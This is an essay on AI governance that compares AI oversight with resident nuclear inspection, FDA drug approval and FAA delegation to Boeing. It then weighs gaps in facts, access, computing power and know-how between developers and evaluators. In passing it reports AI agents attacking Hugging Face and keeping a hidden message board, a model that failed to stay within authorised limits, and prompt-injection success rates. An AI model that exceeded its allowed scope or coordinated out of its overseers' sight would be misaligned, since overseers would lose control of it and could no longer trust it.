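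US nuclear regulators took seven years to expand resident inspection from a trial to every operating plant. The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began sending inspectors to live near plants in 1974, and 20 were in place in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had planned to have 49 inspectors on site by that September but had only 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. It then planned for 157 by late 1980, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating plant.

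The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its inspectors rather than expecting to hire people who already know everything. Inspectors must qualify before they work alone, and then take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they inspect. The NRC also had an advantage that no AI regulator has, because the American government had developed nuclear technology itself and employed many people who understood it.

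Two inspectors at a plant had access to it but could not check everything, so someone still had to decide what they should look at. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), a review by Congress's auditors, found room for improvement in how the NRC ran its inspections. When the country had 110 operating reactors, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog critical of the agency, complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that owners claimed to have made.

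### Self-regulation with and without a threat

Reactor owners also began to police one another in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) months after the Three Mile Island accident. Advocates of self-regulation often cite INPO as their best example. It sends teams to inspect and grade each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, so they know how to run a reactor and can compare one plant with many others.

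*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) is the classic account of self-regulation in the US nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, owners realised that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, graded each plant and told chief executives one another's grades at a private meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

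Several unusual conditions made this possible. American electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by sharing lessons. Only a few dozen owned reactors, and all of those joined INPO. They also knew that the NRC could close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. Its pressure helped force out the company's leaders only after the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty.

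Like nuclear plant owners, frontier developers could all face strict rules after one company's disaster. But they compete for the same customers, and American developers have no licence that an agency could withdraw. It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed to nuclear safety. Every owner joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and some of the improvement may be due to the NRC's inspectors or to better equipment and training.

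In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution. It did not send outside inspectors to check that members followed the codes, and a company that ignored them faced no real penalty.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the plants of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical plants. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, where federal law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and allowed for differences in toxicity and in the size and type of plant. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The study measured pollution, not accidents.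 Plants report their own releases, so the figures may contain errors, but these seem unlikely to make only the members look worse.

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster and relied on companies' knowledge of their own business. INPO also had expert inspections, financial consequences and a regulator able to close plants. The AI developers' Frontier Model Forum currently looks more like Responsible Care, because it publishes recommendations and does not inspect its members. King and Lenox, like Behn and colleagues, could check an industry's claims only because the law required companies to report comparable figures.

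### How drug reviewers built their expertise

The US Food and Drug Administration also started with too few experts. A 1938 law required companies to send it evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them sell the drug if the agency did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval before selling it.

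The US Food and Drug Administration had to judge whether thousands of drugs already on sale were effective, which their makers had never been required to show. It did not have the staff, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of specialists. By 1984 the agency had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051, or nearly a third, ineffective.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with the power to refuse approval. The agency can insist on good trials because a company cannot get approval without the results, and it can make an informed decision because it has seen the trials. A company has to register a drug before testing it on people, so officials know about the trial. They see the results at roughly the same time as the company, although in less detail, and eventually receive a huge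 file on the drug.

This routine both informs regulators and trains them, because their reviewers read files from many companies. But regulators see less of the drugs that companies abandon, and those failures may be the most instructive. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes a similar approach to AI, in which regulators examine safety evidence directly and developers bear the burden of proof.

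Approval also leads companies to run more tests, because the agency usually demands more evidence than they would gather for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so even a rich one has reason to keep the reviewers' trust. AI developers also depend on their newest models, so the same pressure would probably work on them.

Cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the FDA's approach to testing drugs in phases. The agency could also rely on a large medical profession outside the drug companies, with its own standards and trial data. AI evaluators are far fewer, and most of them depend on developers for access to models.

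The FDA's influence falls sharply once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of them, or 31%. A government that let an AI developer release a model on a promise to finish the safety tests later should expect many of those tests to be late.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

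The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification on its behalf. When it was certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. They were meant to handle familiar matters while the agency concentrated on whatever was new or dangerous.

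The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. False readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the agency. According to the 2020 final report of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The report also describes a 2012 simulator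 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several employees who were acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not hear of it.

The Boeing employees who had a duty to the FAA had the expertise and access that outside evaluators of AI lack, but they worked for a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus. The FAA's own judgement was also poor, and more information would not have been enough unless the agency was willing to act on it. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

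American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the 737 MAX crashes, when the FAA was already delegating certification work to manufacturers. Delegation failed on a new function whose importance the FAA did not understand and depended on Boeing to point out. Almost every frontier model has new abilities, so delegated certification of AI would face this problem with almost every release. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf.

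### Where AI differs

Regulators in these industries mostly agree on what counts as harm. Banks can record whether a borrower defaults, and doctors have established measurements for liver damage. Nobody has a comparable scale that covers both a chatbot that encourages a delusion and a model that helps someone make a virus. Even good measures can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that officials ran financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis but didn't assume a large enough fall in house prices.

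An AI regulator would also find it harder to define what it was approving. A drug is the same molecule after approval, whereas a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. An abandoned drug does little harm, but an unreleased model could be stolen or cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would need to begin before a large training run. Regulators would first have to know about the run. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, insurers and funding bodies, while the clearest outward sign of a training run may be the computing power it uses.

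Older industries also give regulators more time. A German bank had to use a model for three years before using it to calculate its capital requirements, and Boeing spent about five years getting the MAX certified. UK AISI was testing GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that September. At that pace, a drug-style review of a model could finish after the company had replaced it. Resident inspection would fit better, because an inspector who stays at a company does not have to start again with each product.

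The largest difference between AI and these industries may be their accident records. Thousands of companies borrowed from banks and some defaulted every year, so Behn and colleagues could show that the banks were too optimistic. If five AI developers each told a regulator that their chance of causing a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 a year, the regulator would expect to wait 200 years for the first one. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the expected wait would still be 20 years, and until then the developers' records would look perfect either way.

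## Is the gap widening or narrowing?

Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and drug reviewers had years to learn their industries. AI regulators can close the gap with developers only if they learn faster than developers do. No single measure tracks the gap. Outsiders lack facts, access, capacity and tacit knowledge, and these shortfalls have not all changed in the same direction.

### Facts: more about policies, less about training

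The best-known measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have issued since 2023. Companies score one point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as the size of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

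These averages are not comparable. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Another 55 were new, and the rest were rewritten versions of old ones, often stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Data collection also changed. Every company scored in 2024 had submitted a report, but in 2025 the index team had to search for information about six of the 13 companies itself.

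The apparent fall partly reflects a change in which companies were covered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which were not in the 2024 edition, averaged 21.5 in 2025, while the nine companies in both editions averaged 49. Leaving out the four newcomers removes about half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out.

Some signs of growing secrecy don't depend on the scoring. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

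Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that companies disclose less about training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the numbers of notable models in these two categories were about equal. Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, so these counts describe prominent models, not the whole field.

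Outsiders can recover some of the missing facts. Epoch estimates a model's computing power from its hardware or, failing that, its benchmark scores. But an estimate from benchmark scores can't show whether a company used more computing power than its results suggest, which a safety regulator might want to know.

The index also counts facts that have little to do with safety, such as water use. The table separates two groups of items for the largest American developers. Each company's 2024 score is its 2025 score plus its reported fall.

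| Company | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Items on risks met, 2025 | Items on computing power met, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 60% | 0% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 20% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% | 0% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0% | 11% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more about risks than about the computing power they used, as one would expect if they were protecting commercial secrets. But a test result is of limited use to someone who can't examine the test. Of the 13 companies, only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluations. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap ruined SWE-bench Verified.

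IBM scored 95, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that transparency depends mainly on a company's choices. They are partly right, since IBM disclosed every item on data, computing and training methods without obvious disaster. But IBM spent about $10 million on the model it was scored for. A company that had spent hundreds of millions would have more to lose by publishing its methods.

Companies have become more open about their policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies also disclose more about security. One study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections, some of them because they were asked to for the index. Future of Life Institute's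 *AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against taking policies at face value, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Outsiders may therefore know more now about what companies promise, but those promises have become less firm.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes down, but METR received the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol only as part of its special access. The newer designs that worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed would let a model write down less of its reasoning. The developer's staff would then have less to read, so the gap between them and outsiders could narrow because both knew less.

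The public also learns about failures from sources that companies do not control. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more AI use or more reporting. The database also leans towards English-language news and misses most of what happens inside developers.

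These measures exclude what companies tell governments in confidence. The European Commission could not demand a developer's test records until August 2026, and California received no incident reports under SB 53 before January 2026. The information gap between developers and officials has probably narrowed since then, but the public cannot see by how much.

### Access: open models follow closely, but from a later start

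Open-weight models give outsiders full access to models close in capability to the best closed ones, after a delay. Epoch AI first estimated the average delay at three months and later at four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a delay of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. On hacking tasks, UK AISI's latest estimate is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10.

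These figures don't establish a trend. Epoch's estimate has grown by a month while UK AISI's has shrunk, but they measure different abilities. The delay also depends on when someone measures it, because every major release changes it. On September 1, 2026, the best open model was five points behind the leader on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with an average gap of eight.

Mozilla's own figures show how unstable such estimates can be. They imply that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but it is more likely that the trends rest on too few models. Errors in single results also matter, as METR's halved estimate for GPT-5.4 showed.

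Published estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones also understate the gap, because they count from the closed model's public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If a company did the same today, and an open model matched the released one four months later, outsiders would be studying abilities that the company had been working with for ten months. A longer period of internal use would widen the gap even if the published estimates stayed the same.

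An open model can also be a poor substitute for a closed one in safety research. The security company Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which attackers try to control a model through instructions hidden in a web page or document. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model. A researcher who had studied only the open model would know a good deal about prompt injection but almost nothing about how well Google's defences work.

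Evidence about internal deployment has grown since Apollo Research warned about the practice in 2025, and it suggests that developers are using unreleased models more heavily. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely before its restricted release in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while one of the models running them was unreleased. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before staff begin using a model widely.

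It is harder to say whether internal use lasts longer than it used to. Companies don't publish the dates on which staff first use a model, and competition gives them a reason to release quickly. GPT-4's six months and Anthropic's few months with Mythos are too few cases to show a trend. A regulator could measure this better by requiring developers to report each model's release date and the date staff first used it.

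Some of the most capable models now reach only selected customers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public only in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September.

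These restrictions may well be right, since they keep models from criminals as well as researchers. But they leave the public least able to examine the most dangerous models, so a company's more responsible decisions can widen the gap. They also make access for government institutes and embedded evaluators more important, including access under the limited agreements that OpenAI signed in November. Without it, a company that decides not to release a model could keep using it internally with no outside oversight.

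### Capacity: growing on both sides, at different speeds

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A handful of companies own or rent much of it. If a public institute doubled its computing power every year, which would be generous by government standards, and the leading developers grew at the global rate, then after three years the institute would have eight times its starting capacity and the developers 36 times theirs. The institute's computing power relative to the developers' would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

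Universities have already fallen behind in building models. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models, academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Academic researchers can still test models that others have built, which may matter more for safety than building them.

The gap in total computing power is less worrying than it looks, because an evaluator only needs to afford the tests, not match a developer's data centres. It matters more whether the cost of a good test is rising faster than evaluators' budgets, and for tests of AI agents it may be.

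When UK AISI gave models ten times as many tokens in a hacking test, their performance was still improving at the highest budget. If a million tokens cost an average of $5, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost $50,000 at 10 million tokens per attempt and $500,000 at 100 million. An outside evaluator that economises may underestimate what the model can do, and a well-funded attacker might discover the capabilities it missed first. The same increase costs developers less because they pay to run their own machines, not the price they charge customers.

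The gap affects nonprofits most. METR and Redwood Research received no payment for their work on the Hugging Face attack and relied on $400,000 of OpenAI credits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). That is less than $600 for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part. The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating for these credits.

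Older abilities become cheaper to test because newer models often match last year's leaders at a lower price. Mozilla calculates that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one and scores only three points lower on a common index. Lower prices help evaluators learn what attackers can already do, but evaluators testing a new frontier model have to pay that model's price for enough attempts to find its rare failures.

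Public institutions are multiplying as well. Stanford HAI lists five countries with fully operational AI safety or security institutes, two more that have launched one, and four with institutes in development. However, the number of institutes is a poor measure of what they can do. UK AISI's technical staff has roughly tripled since 2024, but CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while the companies it tests grew enormously. Governments can test more than they could in early 2023, before either institute existed. Relative to developers, Britain may have kept pace in staff but not in computing power, and the United States has probably fallen behind in both.

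### Know-how: fewer places to learn it

How much tacit knowledge outsiders have depends on where people can build models. Stanford and Tsinghua universities each contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A doctoral student in that period had some chance of helping to build a model that the whole field would study. In 2025, academia produced one notable model, and a student who wanted that experience usually had to join a company.

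The number of models is only an indirect measure of where researchers go. A student can learn to evaluate models without ever training a notable one. UK AISI has recruited leaders from the companies it tests, and Ryan Greenblatt stayed outside the industry when he moved from Redwood to METR. But companies also hire people who assess their transparency. Kevin Klyman, one of the main contributors to the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. The team had finished scoring by then, he had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. This protected the index from a conflict of interest, but it still lost an experienced assessor.

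Public bodies can buy some of this experience. Building a model the size of IBM's Granite 3 8B costs about $10 million, including the data work and the experiments before the final run. UK AISI could afford to train one occasionally, and its staff would learn how training runs go wrong. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, which any university can study closely.

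Developers can't learn everything from small models. A team that had trained only modest chatbots would recognise a corrupted dataset or a badly designed reward, but might not think to look for agents leaving notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did.

The use of AI in AI research could turn some of developers' tacit knowledge into written records. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, though this probably doesn't make research four times faster. But if agents run many of the experiments, their instructions, code and logs will record decisions that engineers once made by instinct, and a company could give those records to an evaluator.

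The same change could make the knowledge that people bring into government go out of date sooner. Suppose that half of what a tester knows about frontier models goes out of date every two years. After four years in government, a quarter would still be useful. If faster research cut that period to one year, only about 6% would be. A government institute would then need to replace or retrain its staff much more often, and the short postings that Michael Kratsios suggested would seem less of a compromise.

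Automation could also reduce what developers know. If a company's agents write its training code and run its tests, its staff may be able to tell that a result is good but not explain why. OpenAI's agents ran a message board for weeks before the people responsible for the affected system understood what it was. If that becomes normal, outsiders would be less far behind developers' staff, but the staff would be less reliable advisers on safety. The argument for letting developers define safety practice assumes that their staff have the relevant knowledge.

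### Does checking developers require a fortune?

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI innovation and law programme at the University of Texas School of Law, told the Broadband Breakfast panel in September 2026 that the world is becoming a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to tokens and graphics chips can do the research needed to hold the laboratories accountable. Who can run the longest tests already depends on money, and few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

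Much of the work of checking a company takes little computing power. EU officials noticed gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents by reading them, and METR and Redwood noticed missing transcripts because they knew what a complete set should look like. The argument from developers' information advantage is strongest for measuring the most a model can do and weakest for finding out whether a company followed its own rules.

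The opposite view is that better models will also make evaluators more productive. The transparency index provides an unusually direct test. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for the public disclosures of the six companies that had not submitted reports. A human team did the same search separately, which took weeks. For the average company, the agent found more than the human team on 13 of the 100 items and less on 8.

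The agent was much less helpful where companies were most secretive. It found more than the people did on at most one of the 34 items about data, computing and training methods, and it missed information on up to eight. Many of those facts appeared in a few long documents that needed careful reading, and others were not public. An evaluator with a very capable assistant can search everything a company has published in an afternoon, but can't find a test record that the company has never released.

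Someone also has to check the AI assistant's work. The index team found that its agent returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and experts often had to tell the difference. METR and Redwood had a similar problem with the agents that read OpenAI's transcripts. Reading is also only part of an evaluation. If an evaluation takes six days of reading records and four of judgement, interviews and negotiating access, making the reading ten times faster would cut the total from ten days to 4.6. Even instant reading would leave four days of work. The developer's team would gain at least as much from the same tools.

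The optimists' strongest argument is that evaluators don't have to match developers. A nonprofit that needs to read every transcript from a dangerous training run, but can't today, could do so with a cheap and reliable AI assistant, even if the developer remained far ahead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws for under $50 a run in some cases. At $50 a run, even METR and Redwood's $400,000 would have bought 8,000 attempts to break a company's defences.

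That advantage depends on evaluators being allowed to use the best models. Safety filters in the leading commercial models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the July attack. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it approves. An evaluator without approval would have to look for flaws in OpenAI's systems with a weaker tool than OpenAI's own staff use.

Outsiders also need to know whether the tool is biased towards its maker. The transparency index's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it searched for information on. The team reduced the risk of bias by having people do the same search and review what the agent found. Those checks are harder when the task is to read millions of lines of logs. Evaluators can instead run models from two competing companies, or run an open-weight model on their own machines, though it will probably be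 a few months behind the leading models.

Governments could supply much of what evaluators can't afford. Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist at the Federal Communications Commission, told the same panel that the United States needs a body to track AI systematically, like the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its funding in 1995. Congress could give such a body computing power to lend to universities and nonprofits, so that they would not have to ask the developers they are investigating for credits.
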